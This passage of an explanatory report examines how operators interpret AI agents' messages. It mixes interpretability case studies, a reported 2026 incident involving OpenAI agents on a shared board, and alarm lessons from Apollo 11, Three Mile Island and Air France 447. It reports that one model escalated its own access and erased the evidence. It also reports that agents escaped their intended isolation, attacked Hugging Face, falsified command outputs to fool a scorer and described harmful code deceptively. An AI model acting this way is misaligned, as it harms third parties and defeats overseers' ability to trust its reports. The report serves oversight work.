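The game measures whether an investigator finds a persistent trait, so it provides little evidence about how quickly one could explain a single event. The same kinds of tools that succeeded in the game also failed in Karvonen and colleagues' test. Training a model narrowly to have a strange trait may make that trait unusually easy to find.

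Anthropic has also used NLAs on unplanned behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed that word to "champagne". These early references led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

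In another case, someone had rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

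Opus 4.6 also had episodes that more closely resemble the cooling agent's forty lines. It repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, while its written calculations kept reaching 24, and it sounded more and more frustrated. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used an NLA to investigate. A reader could have found the contradiction from the transcript alone, but not its cause.

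Readings about intent are harder to confirm. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a system than it was allowed, then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. That may be correct, but a decoder could also infer this motive from the commands, as someone reading the transcript might.

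### An illustrative diagnosis of the cooling fault

The following diagnosis is an example with invented results, and real readings would rarely be this clear. The site runs an open model on its own servers. Engineers have prepared a leak probe, a J-lens and a simulator. The agent's pressure readings all come from one sensor.

| When | Reading | Invented result | Effect on the seven explanations |
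|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | Live leak probe | 0.94 before the first line, usually below 0.10 | Removes none, but makes a habit or a misleading statement less likely |
| First hour | Search of the transcript | No earlier "HOLD. NOT SAFE." in any tool result or message | Removes copied text |
| First hour | J-lens | "Leak" ranks high before line 1 but not before line 20 | Suggests that a loop produced only the later lines |
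| First hour | Causal check on the first line | Phrase in 17 of 20 runs, 3 of 20 without the leak direction, 16 of 20 without a random direction | Removes a loop or a habit as the source of the first line |
| First hour | Mechanical gauge and a look at the pipe | Normal pressure, dry floor | Removes a true alarm about a leak |
| First day | Simulated faults | Phrase appears with leaks but not with other unusual readings | Removes a special meaning such as "outside the training range" |
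| First day | 200 simulated cases, some rewarding a false warning | Phrase and probe agree in 194 | Makes a misleading statement unlikely |

In the first minute, the operator can't tell a real leak from a faulty sensor, because the probe would read high in both cases. Without having to wait for an internal reading, the operator takes control of the valves away from the agent, starts moving work to another hall, keeps people away from the pipe, and sends a technician with protective equipment to read the mechanical gauge.

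Within the hour, the technician reports that the pressure is normal, so the operator can open the valves and cool the hall. This report is more useful for that decision than any of the internal readings. The causal check shows that the first line depended on the agent's leak state, and the J-lens suggests that the other thirty-nine were copies. If the engineers had removed the leak direction at line 20 instead of line 1, the agent would probably have kept repeating the phrase, and they might have dismissed the whole message as a loop.

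By the end of the day, the best remaining explanation is that the agent sincerely raised a false alarm. The sensor had stuck at a low value, and the agent inferred a leak from that value and held the valves while the hall grew warmer. The agent's statement could still be misleading, because the engineers trained the probe on cases that people had labelled, and it may track what a person would conclude from the dashboard rather than the agent's own estimate. The engineers can run one more test by replaying the afternoon with the correct pressure. If the probe's reading falls and the phrase disappears, they can replace the sensor and review every adjustment the agent has made since the sensor stuck.

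## What investigators could and could not read in agents' messages

The engineers in the cooling example had to explain only one agent, and they could run copies of its model whenever they liked. In August 2026, three investigators were trying to interpret messages from about 1,200 agents, most of which ran on a model the investigators could not query.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

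OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' messages and transcripts, including raw chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could work out in six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

The messages are hard to understand without knowing how the test worked. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many found the message board in the process.

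### A request for help, word by word

Each message was the name of a folder on a server that the agents shared. Names had a maximum length, so agents left out small words, joined the rest with underscores and abbreviated heavily. The first message on the main board was:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

| Part | Meaning | Context that a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| `zz` | This is a message | The agents' usual tool listed folders in reverse alphabetical order, so this prefix put messages at the top |
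| `HELP` | A request | Ordinary English |
| `PHASEONE` | The program in the sender's task | The task description, where the program's name begins with "PhaseOne" |
| `ARV010841` | The flaw that the sender had to use | The task description |
| `NO_CONSUMER` | Nothing in the program uses what the flaw produces, so the flaw can't reveal the flag | The programming sense of "consumer", and the sender's analysis of the program |
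| `SEEK_IDEA` | Please suggest something | Ordinary English, plus the knowledge that the sender thought its task was impossible |

The message means something like "Can anyone help? Nothing in the PhaseOne program uses the output of flaw ARV010841. What should I try?" Someone who saw only the string would understand that the sender wanted help, but not what the problem was. They might also take "consumer" to mean a customer.

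Other agents apparently needed less explanation than investigators did. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents respond at once to messages that seemed too short to understand. They suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. But the only evidence is what the agents wrote and did next, so some of the apparent understanding may have been confident guessing.

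The investigators misread "PHASEONE" for more than two weeks, taking an agent's name to mean the first phase of a project. The sender of the first message took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task, and a later agent with the same task chose a similar name. The later agent organised much of the joint work on the board, so "PHASEONE" kept appearing in messages about shared projects. The mistake lasted because the wrong meaning made sense in so many of these messages. The investigators learned that it was a name only on their third visit, when they could trace almost any message to its author.

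Investigators can use outside records to work out what smaller details mean. Many messages contain "OS" followed by four digits. A message containing "OS2113" announced a new mailbox, which the investigators date to 21:13, so the digits are probably a time of day.

### Private words and commands

An agent was "poisoned" if it had seen its flag through a shortcut. The agents believed that the scorer, the program that marked their answers, would search each transcript for the first appearance of the flag and disqualify any agent that had not obtained it through the specified flaw. They called such a scorer "causal" because it would check what had caused the agent to have the flag. PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL".

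The investigators could define both words with some confidence because many agents used them and explained why in their chains of thought. But the belief behind the words was false. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI did not run this check, and agents could have passed by submitting the flag they already had. A reader who understood exactly what the sender meant by "STRICT_CAUSAL" would still have been misinformed about the scorer. Nothing on the board corrected the error, and only OpenAI could have done so.

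Words that sounded like evidence were no more reliable. After a few agents' software restarted unexpectedly, one agent announced that the latest restart "PROVES" a regular pattern, predicted when the next would happen and told others to prepare. The prediction failed, and other agents soon said so. The word "PROVES" showed how the agent wanted others to treat its claim, which it had based on very few cases.

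The agents also developed commands for managing things they shared, including HOLD, VETO and STOP, and named an "owner" for some tasks. HOLD had the same two uses that make the cooling agent's message hard to read. One agent used it to order others to leave a shared repository alone, and was angry that somebody had changed the repository afterward. Another agent returned after an absence to find that a colleague had taken over its job, and wrote "I_HOLD_writes" to report that it had paused its own work. Without the "I", an operator who saw "HOLD" would have to look at what the sender did next, and at whether other agents stopped, to tell which use was meant.

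Agents often obeyed these commands. In one case, an agent asked the others for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Another time, an agent posted a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. In so short a time, silence was almost no evidence that anyone had agreed to the plan or even read it.

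### Signals that mattered when they stopped

Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off software environment, and containers occasionally reset to an earlier state without warning. The agents wanted to know when and why. An agent called NEWSIG set up a program that posted regular updates to the board, such as this one:

`zzRESETWATCH_NEWSIG/START_T1783803578_U66054`

The number after "T" looks like Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970. If so, it means 20:59:38 UTC on 11 July 2026, which fits the other events. The number after "U" may be the number of seconds the machine had been running, about 18 hours, but Wijk and colleagues don't explain it.

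Engineers call a signal of this kind a heartbeat. From a single update, the other agents could learn only that NEWSIG's program was still running. When the updates stopped, the time of the last one showed when the reset had happened. The investigators counted more than 1,500 automatic messages for tracking resets. A person who opened the board and saw hundreds of nearly identical lines might have assumed they were a repetition loop, stopped reading, and missed the time of the reset. The changing numbers suggest a heartbeat, because a program that reads a clock produces a different number each time, while a loop usually copies the old one.

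An agent's silence was also ambiguous, because a reader could not tell from the board alone whether the agent's container had reset or its run had ended. NEWSIG's heartbeat, for example, stopped early on 12 July. At about 01:30 that morning, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators never discovered why. They had the impression that NEWSIG's system worked as intended, but did not have time to confirm it.

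In an earlier case, an agent announced a dangerous test on its own container and promised to report the result, but never did. Within ten minutes, other agents changed their description of the loss from "LIKELY_PERMANENT" to "CONFIRMED_PERMANENT", apparently only because more time had passed without word from the agent. They were probably right, since the missing agent's transcript ends just after the test.

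Some agents also set up automatic signals meant to fire when the scorer examined their answer. Several set off their own signals by mistake and apologised to the board. The text of a false signal looked just like that of a true one. The investigators found 351 messages that fit the pattern and expect most were false.

### Six days, $400,000 and AI analysts

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Because they split files into fragments, the board contained about 1.2 million entries. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Their understanding changed as OpenAI gave them more of this material.

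| Visit to OpenAI | Transcripts | Entries from the board | What the investigators could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Read selected passages |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Decode files, estimate times, begin tracing messages to their authors |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Trace nearly all messages, find falsified records, correct the reading of "PHASEONE" |

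The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is almost $6 for every message or file on the board, though much of it went on analysing transcripts. An operator with a few minutes and an ordinary budget could do only a small part of this work.

Most of the credits paid for AI analysts. Three people could not read the transcripts themselves, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search them for patterns and pick out passages for a person to read. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues checked samples, but this was slow because messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without much surrounding context, so they had to accept much of what the analysts reported.

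The investigators caught some serious errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and thought the first might have made it sound too serious, because the other agents had approved the submission. The investigators were able to reject that softer reading only because they had looked into the case themselves.

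The analyst might also have misled the investigators deliberately. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the model was describing behaviour it had taken part in. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying but are not confident that they would have noticed one. The earlier advice to have a second model read a suspicious transcript therefore depends on using a model from a different developer, which would be less likely to share the first one's habits, though it may make mistakes of its own.

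Even with this help, the investigators could not understand some of the text. They say they do not know what one agent meant by binding a "forge" or by an "expected leak", and they left out a paraphrase of another passage of reasoning because they were too unsure of it. Sometimes the words were clear but it was unclear what they referred to, and how bad the behaviour was depended on that. One agent thought about keeping a method off the board to avoid a "service patch". It may have meant only that Hugging Face would fix the software, or it may have meant any human response, which would make this an attempt to avoid people's attention. Another agent wanted something "less suspicious", and an analyst argued from the context that it was worried about an automatic filter, not a person.

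Investigators could not ask the agents about their messages, because around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. For the same reason, they could not rerun the model from an earlier point or read its activations. Asking might not have helped much anyway, since one agent, after a reset, found its own messages on the board and did not remember sending them.

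OpenAI allowed the published report to include only thirty passages of raw reasoning, although the private version contained more than a hundred. The published report paraphrases the others and marks the parts the investigators were unsure of, so outsiders cannot check those interpretations against the original words.

#### Reconstructed times

The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and finished, but not when it took each action. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

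Known times tend to occur close together, so this test barely checks the estimates for long stretches in which an agent saw no clock. The estimates are good enough to follow the incident from hour to hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first, and therefore which one copied the other. One falsified record appeared to be older than the message board, which the investigators think may be an error in the times.

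### Transcripts with falsified records

In the cooling example, the operator could check the agent's words against the sensor readings and command results in the transcript, which seem independent of the agent because other software produces them. But in the July incident, agents had falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These transcripts showed a command and a result, but either the command had not run as shown or the result was not its real output. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the transcript with the output "SPOOFTEST".

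The agents were trying to fool the scorer they imagined would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. All the falsified records they found were small tests and easy to recognise. But the search missed at least one agent that had falsified a record, so the 7% figure is probably too low.

The figure is a share of transcripts, and the share of results that are false is far smaller. If each transcript had 1,000 results and each of the 96 had ten false ones, fewer than one result in a thousand would be false. An investigator could safely trust a result picked at random, but investigators look up the result that would confirm or refute a particular claim, and an agent with something to hide would falsify that one. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the results they look up are true.

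The investigators could also have missed skilful falsification, because it would leave a normal-looking transcript. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that there was none. They give better reasons for thinking it unlikely. An agent had to prepare a falsification with steps that were themselves visible in its transcript. Agents often commented on their tests in their chains of thought, but showed no interest in altering what they wrote there. And if some agents had erased all trace of what they did, others would probably have tried and only partly succeeded, but the investigators saw no such cases.

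Transcripts can also be incomplete without tampering. Most of these transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because container resets had wiped it, and an unknown number ended too early.

Once an agent can change the record of its own actions, the transcript is partly another report by that agent. Investigators can still use it to interpret the agent's words, because they learn what a word means from hundreds of uses, and a few false results would not change that. To verify the agent's reports, they need a record that the agent could not reach. The transcripts suggest that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, and Hugging Face separately reported cutting them off that day. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and these agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes. In the cooling hall, a mechanical gauge or a valve controller that keeps its log on a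 separate machine would provide a similar check.

By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored the message board, so they might have been able to alter the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered it in any important way, because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and because the agents had little reason to alter the board.

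### What the investigators established

Much of the account is still well supported, mainly because Wijk and colleagues could match messages on the board to the transcripts. They started from a message, found the action that had posted it, and read the agent's reasoning just before that action. Then they looked for the agents that had read the message and checked what those agents did next. The author's reasoning and the readers' actions both provided evidence of what the message meant.

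To estimate how much they were missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random and had an analyst search for the author of each. The analyst found the exact action for 93 of them and a likely author for another six. With one failure in 100, the true share of messages from agents in the collection could still be as low as about 95%, but that is enough to support general statements about what happened on the board. Earlier, on the second visit, the investigators had run the same check on 15 messages about the attack and could trace only 3, so they knew that the 285 transcripts they had been reading left out most of the agents involved.

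The method also shows how a convention spread. On 9 July, one agent created and announced a mailbox folder that nobody ever used. Several hours later, another agent had trouble with the length of the board's main list and thought of the same solution. It reasoned that it was introducing "a new convention" and told others how to use it. About eight hours after that, a third agent looked at a similar mailbox and decided in its chain of thought to copy the idea. The agents' reasoning showed that at least two of them had probably invented the convention separately, whereas the folder names alone would have looked like one invention with many copies.

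The investigators have weaker evidence for their conclusion that the attack was mainly a search for clues about scoring. An analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classed 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. It also classed 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

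The agents also had trouble verifying messages, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and by the end of that day, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that a message came from the same agent as earlier messages signed with the same key, but not that the message is true. In at least one case, an agent appeared to trust a signature without checking it.

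### Invented expressions in Emergence's simulated societies

The agents on the message board had reasons to be brief. In September 2026, Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, reported that agents had also developed their own expressions without a shared emergency. The laboratory created eight simulated worlds of ten agents each. Seven worlds used a single developer's model and the eighth used a mixture. The agents managed resources, built tools, talked and voted for 16 days in most worlds. Nobody told them to invent a language. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists several expressions that the researchers could interpret.

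| Expression | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | Past actions are on record and will count for or against an agent | Almost 5,000 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | GPT | A confirmed absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |

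The researchers could not interpret some of the agents' phrases, such as "mouthless action-change" and "True Kintsugi". Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of mending pottery with gold, but that doesn't explain what the agents meant by "True Kintsugi".

According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian news article based on the full report, 40% of messages in the Gemini world were rated as opaque, compared with 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. La Nación reports that opacity rose sharply in the first days and peaked at almost 55% for Gemini, while the Qwen and Mistral worlds nearly always stayed below 5%.

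According to The Insider, language models made the ratings, not people, although La Nación describes these as messages that the researchers could not understand. The models were told to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general sense of a message. Models have disagreed when grading the legibility of reasoning, so the exact percentages may depend on the grader. Each developer's model had only one world, so some of the differences between worlds may also be due to chance. The rise in opacity within a world is more convincing, provided that the same graders rated the early and late messages.

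#### Readings of the new expressions

Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read some of the transcripts. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) quotes him describing them as "very much Finnegans Wake and Flann O'Brien", a mixture of poetic language, technical language and ordinary metaphor. He also compared them to professional jargon, which only members of a group understand.

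The literary comparison describes how the messages sound. The comparison with jargon is more useful to an interpreter because it can be tested. If an expression is jargon, someone who has read enough earlier messages should be able to predict what agents will do when they see it. "Cold read" would probably pass this test, since agents should respond by arranging an independent check. Nobody has proposed a testable meaning for "mouthless action-change".

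Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for about twenty years how groups come to share words, sees a familiar process in the worlds (Baronchelli, 2026, *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*). One agent introduces an expression, others adopt it, and soon they use it without explanation. In one world, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". A Claude agent later wrote that a paper had eaten three cold hands and become more honest each time, which presumably meant that three reviews had improved it. If agents explain an expression only when it is new, an operator who starts reading in the second week won't understand it, even though the explanation is in the first week's messages.

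Euronews ran the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), and La Nación's headline claimed that the agents had invented a language to keep humans out. The study does not support these claims. According to The Insider, the researchers note that shared jargon is not in itself a sign of deliberate concealment. SmarterArticles, a blog, also rejects the idea of a secret language, but it accepts the warning of Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, that people may be able to see everything agents say without understanding it.

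*GlossoGen* (2026), an experiment from the same month, gives a clearer idea of what can produce shorthand. Its agents handled a simulated emergency in which each had different information and a limited message budget. With the right combination of a limited budget, a chance to review what had happened afterwards, and a capable enough model, the agents developed new, non-English languages that people found very hard to read. The languages had rules for forming new words and phrases. New agents could learn these languages, sometimes even when their models were too weak to invent one.

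That is encouraging for interpreters, because a language a newcomer can learn must have some regularity. Engineers could give a fresh model the old messages and have it translate the new ones. They would still have to check the translations against what the agents did, for the same reasons the Hugging Face investigators had to check their analysts.

The most repeated expression in Emergence's study was one of the easiest to understand. SmarterArticles reports that the Mistral agents used "the ledger remembers" more than five thousand times. The slightly lower count for "ledger remembers who" probably covers only the longer form. If all ten agents ran for the full 16 days, each used the phrase about 31 times a day on average. It began as a warning that others would remember what an agent had done, but with such frequent use it may have become a habit, reinforced by the copies already in each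 agent's context. An operator who understood the phrase would therefore still learn very little from another use of it.

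## How operators handled terse alarms in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation

Operators acted on short, repeated signals long before AI agents produced them. The Apollo 11 astronauts landed safely after their computer raised five alarms. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France flight 447, people misread or ignored signals that could have helped them prevent the accidents.

### The program alarms on Apollo 11

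On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were about five minutes into their descent to the Moon when a warning light came on and their computer displayed the code 1202. The transcript in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal* shows 27 seconds between Armstrong reporting the alarm and Houston telling him to continue. When code 1201 appeared about four minutes later, Houston started to reply after six seconds: "We're Go. Same type."

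Both codes meant that the computer had more work than it could finish. Eyles (2004), who wrote part of the landing software, explains how this happened in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. The computer gave each program, or job, a block of memory called a core set, which the job kept until it finished. There were eight core sets, and jobs with more complex calculations also needed one of five larger blocks. Every two seconds, the computer started a new copy of its main job, which calculated the spacecraft's position, steered it and set the engine's thrust. A copy that ran late kept its memory while the next one started, so unfinished copies built up until the computer had no memory for another. Code 1202 meant that no core set was free, and code 1201 meant that no larger block was free.

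The extra work came from the electronics that connected the computer to a radar the crew did not need for landing. Two counters in the computer were each changing up to 6,400 times a second, and each change took 11.72 microseconds, so together they used up to 15% of the computer's time. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) gives this calculation and says that the programmers had allowed for an unexpected loss of only about 10%.

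After each alarm, the computer restarted its software. It cleared the unfinished copies, resumed the latest one and dropped optional functions, including a display that Aldrin had requested. Early in the descent, this was enough to end the overload. Later, the software that let the crew choose a landing site added work that a restart could not remove, and three alarms came within 42 seconds.

Each of these alarms signaled a new overload, so their frequency was informative, and Houston's rule used it. According to Eyles, a recent review had concluded that the landing could continue after a 1202 unless the alarm came too often or the spacecraft left its planned path. By contrast, a line copied in a repetition loop may contain no new information.

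Controllers could check the path without relying on the alarm. The gap between the altitude measured by the landing radar and the altitude calculated by the computer shrank from 2,900 feet to 900 after the crew let the computer use the radar data. The engine also reduced its thrust on time, a sensitive sign that the guidance was working properly with the information it had. But this didn't show that all the information was right. Armstrong had timed landmarks passing below and realised that they would land beyond the target. The computer's data did not reflect this.

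Whether the alarms were coming too often was harder to judge, and Eyles gives no number for the limit. Houston said "go" after each of the three late alarms. Armstrong then took partial manual control to avoid a rocky area, which also reduced the computer's work. No more alarms followed, so nobody knows how many more the controllers would have accepted.

#### The list on Garman's console

Houston could answer quickly because of a mistake a few weeks before the flight, when mission controllers unnecessarily aborted a simulated landing after a 1201 alarm. *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* reports that Steve Bales, the controller responsible for the guidance system, then asked his deputy, Jack Garman, to list the codes and what they meant. *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, the web page for a later talk by Garman, shows the handwritten sheet. It came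 from a quick study of all the alarms and was under the plastic cover of his console during the landing.

People who knew the computer better but had no list found the decision harder. Martin (1994), in *Apollo 11*, describes engineers at MIT who understood that the computer was overloaded but could not work out the immediate danger. Martin, a senior manager there, had never heard of such an alarm in testing. Eyles (1989) recalled that his mind "screamed for an abort". Michael Collins, who was in orbit, recounts in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that he looked for alarm 1202 in his checklist, but Houston answered before he found it.

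The list showed controllers how to respond but not why the computer was overloaded. Engineers found the cause the next day, after one of them, George Silver, remembered seeing the radar electronics slow the computer in a test. They passed the answer to Houston less than an hour before the astronauts were due to leave the Moon.

The list also had not reached everyone who needed it. Aldrin handled the computer in the spacecraft, but nobody had told him which alarms were safe to ignore, and he later said he had been "very much in the dark". Even alarms that Houston correctly judged harmless distracted the crew. Armstrong said that he and Aldrin had concentrated on them instead of studying the landing site.

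### The misleading light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but then stuck open and let coolant escape. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether it had closed.

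Operators took about two hours and 22 minutes to stop the leak by closing another valve, according to the trade news site BTW Media. During that time, other instrument readings conflicted with the light. The drain pipe was hotter than normal, coolant pressure was falling, and water and radiation were building up in the reactor's containment building.

The light correctly showed the command, but operators took it to show the valve's position. Someone reading an AI agent's messages could make the same mistake. If the cooling agent writes "valve 3 closed", it may have read a position sensor on the valve or only sent the command to close it. The wording doesn't show which, so the operator has to find out where the information came from.

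Operators also missed lights that were correct. Fourteen seconds into the accident, one operator saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but did not notice two lights showing that valves on both pipes were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light. Nobody knows why he missed the other, according to the Commission's report, as quoted in Physics Today. Operators found the closed valves and opened them after eight minutes.

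By then, the operators had many other signals to deal with. According to Hanover College's lecture notes, *Three Mile Island*, more than 100 alarms went off in two minutes, while the computer's printer could print one item every four seconds. It would have printed 30 alarms in that time and needed almost five more minutes for the rest. An operator who relied on the printout would have been reading outdated information about the plant.

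Many alarms at Three Mile Island were lit even when the plant was running normally. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the accident that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. An alarm that is always lit is no evidence of a fault, and it makes new alarms harder to notice.

Other investigations blamed the accident on operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that it would have been minor if operators had left the emergency cooling on, but thought operator error did not explain its fundamental causes. The Commission's explanation is more useful to designers because they can change a light or an alarm system but can't ensure that operators are never confused.

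### The stall warning on Air France 447

Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

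The aircraft's stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped at about the time the captain returned from his rest break, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning stopped because the measured airspeed had dropped below 60 knots, at which point the system rejected its measurements of the wings' angle.

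When the copilot lowered the nose, the angle of attack decreased, the measurements became valid again and the stall warning came back. The BEA found that on at least two occasions he seemed to react by raising the nose, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning. From inside the cockpit, lowering the nose appeared to cause the alarm, although it was the correct action.

Below 60 knots, this warning was absent whether or not the aircraft was stalled, so the crew could not treat its absence as evidence that nothing was wrong, as they normally could with a reliable warning. A different sound or message for "stall warning unavailable" would have let them distinguish a missing warning from the absence of a stall. The cooling agent's operators need the same distinction because, if the agent stops writing "NOT SAFE", the danger may have passed, the sensor may have failed, or the agent may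 have stopped running.

The warning's switching on and off does not explain the whole accident. The crew had already failed to respond when it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned. Flying magazine reported that neither copilot mentioned the warning. The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew either thought it was false or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign that they were flying too fast, but the cockpit recording is not enough to determine which.

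A message that the airspeed measurements had failed would also have helped the crew, but none appeared. The aircraft's computers had detected the sudden fall in measured airspeed and rejected the data, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. New messages kept replacing old ones on the screen, and reading them distracted the crew from flying.

### False alarms and trust

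Air France's pilots failed to act on the stall warning, and BEA found that crews on earlier flights with failed airspeed measurements had also tended to treat it as false. At high altitude, moderate turbulence can briefly set off the warning without endangering the aircraft, as long as the crew keeps the speed, thrust and angle of the nose steady. BEA thought such harmless warnings could make pilots less likely to believe a real one.

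Laboratory research supports this. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton sometimes interrupted volunteers with alarms while they worked on a task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten volunteers responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, so when only 25% were true, they ignored about three-quarters of them. Almost all the others responded to every alarm or to none.

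This is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are true. In the earlier calculation, a message from the cooling agent had an 8.7% chance of reflecting a real fault. Operators who acted on 8.7% of such messages at random would miss about 91% of the faults. If moving work to another hall costs one unit and an unprevented fault costs fifty, they would lose about 406 units for every 100 messages, compared with 100 units if they always moved the work. The experiment did not test alarms this unreliable, and laboratory volunteers have less to lose than operators. But the result suggests that telling operators to take every warning seriously won't be enough if most warnings are false.

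The number of alarms also matters. Many plants follow alarm guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants. EEMUA considers fewer than one alarm every ten minutes per operator acceptable in normal running. After a major disturbance, it considers up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes manageable and more than 100 excessive. Three Mile Island had more than 100 alarms in two minutes, if the lecture notes are right.

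By this standard, the cooling agent's forty lines would overwhelm an operator if each one counted as an alarm. The display software could show one line with a count and the times of the first and last copies. It should combine only exact repeats, because merging messages like the OpenAI agents' reset signals would lose the times those messages contain.

### Fixed codes for an AI agent

Garman could write his list because someone had already defined each code. The Apollo software displayed 1202 when a job needed a core set and none was free, and engineers could find the one place in the code that triggered it in a printed listing. A language model's phrases have no such definitions, so operators have to infer their meaning from past uses.

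Developers can avoid some of this work by giving an agent a short list of alarm codes and having ordinary software reject any alarm that isn't on the list. The cooling agent's list might begin like this.

| Code | Meaning | Evidence the software attaches | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The agent has stopped adjusting the valves | Last command the valve controller accepted, with its time | Take over the valves |
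| A2 | The agent wants people to leave the valves alone because it suspects a leak | Pressure readings, with the sensor's name and time | Keep people away and read the mechanical gauge |
| A3 | Two instruments disagree | Both readings | Trust neither until someone has checked them |
| A4 | The agent has found a problem that fits no other code | The last hour of the transcript | Run the cooling by hand and call an engineer |

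Codes A1 and A2 separate the two meanings of "HOLD", which called for opposite actions. The evidence should come from software that the agent cannot change, because an agent can misquote a reading, and some agents have falsified their own records. A separate program should also send a regular heartbeat signal, so that operators don't mistake the silence of a failed alarm system for a sign that nothing is wrong.

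#### When the code is wrong

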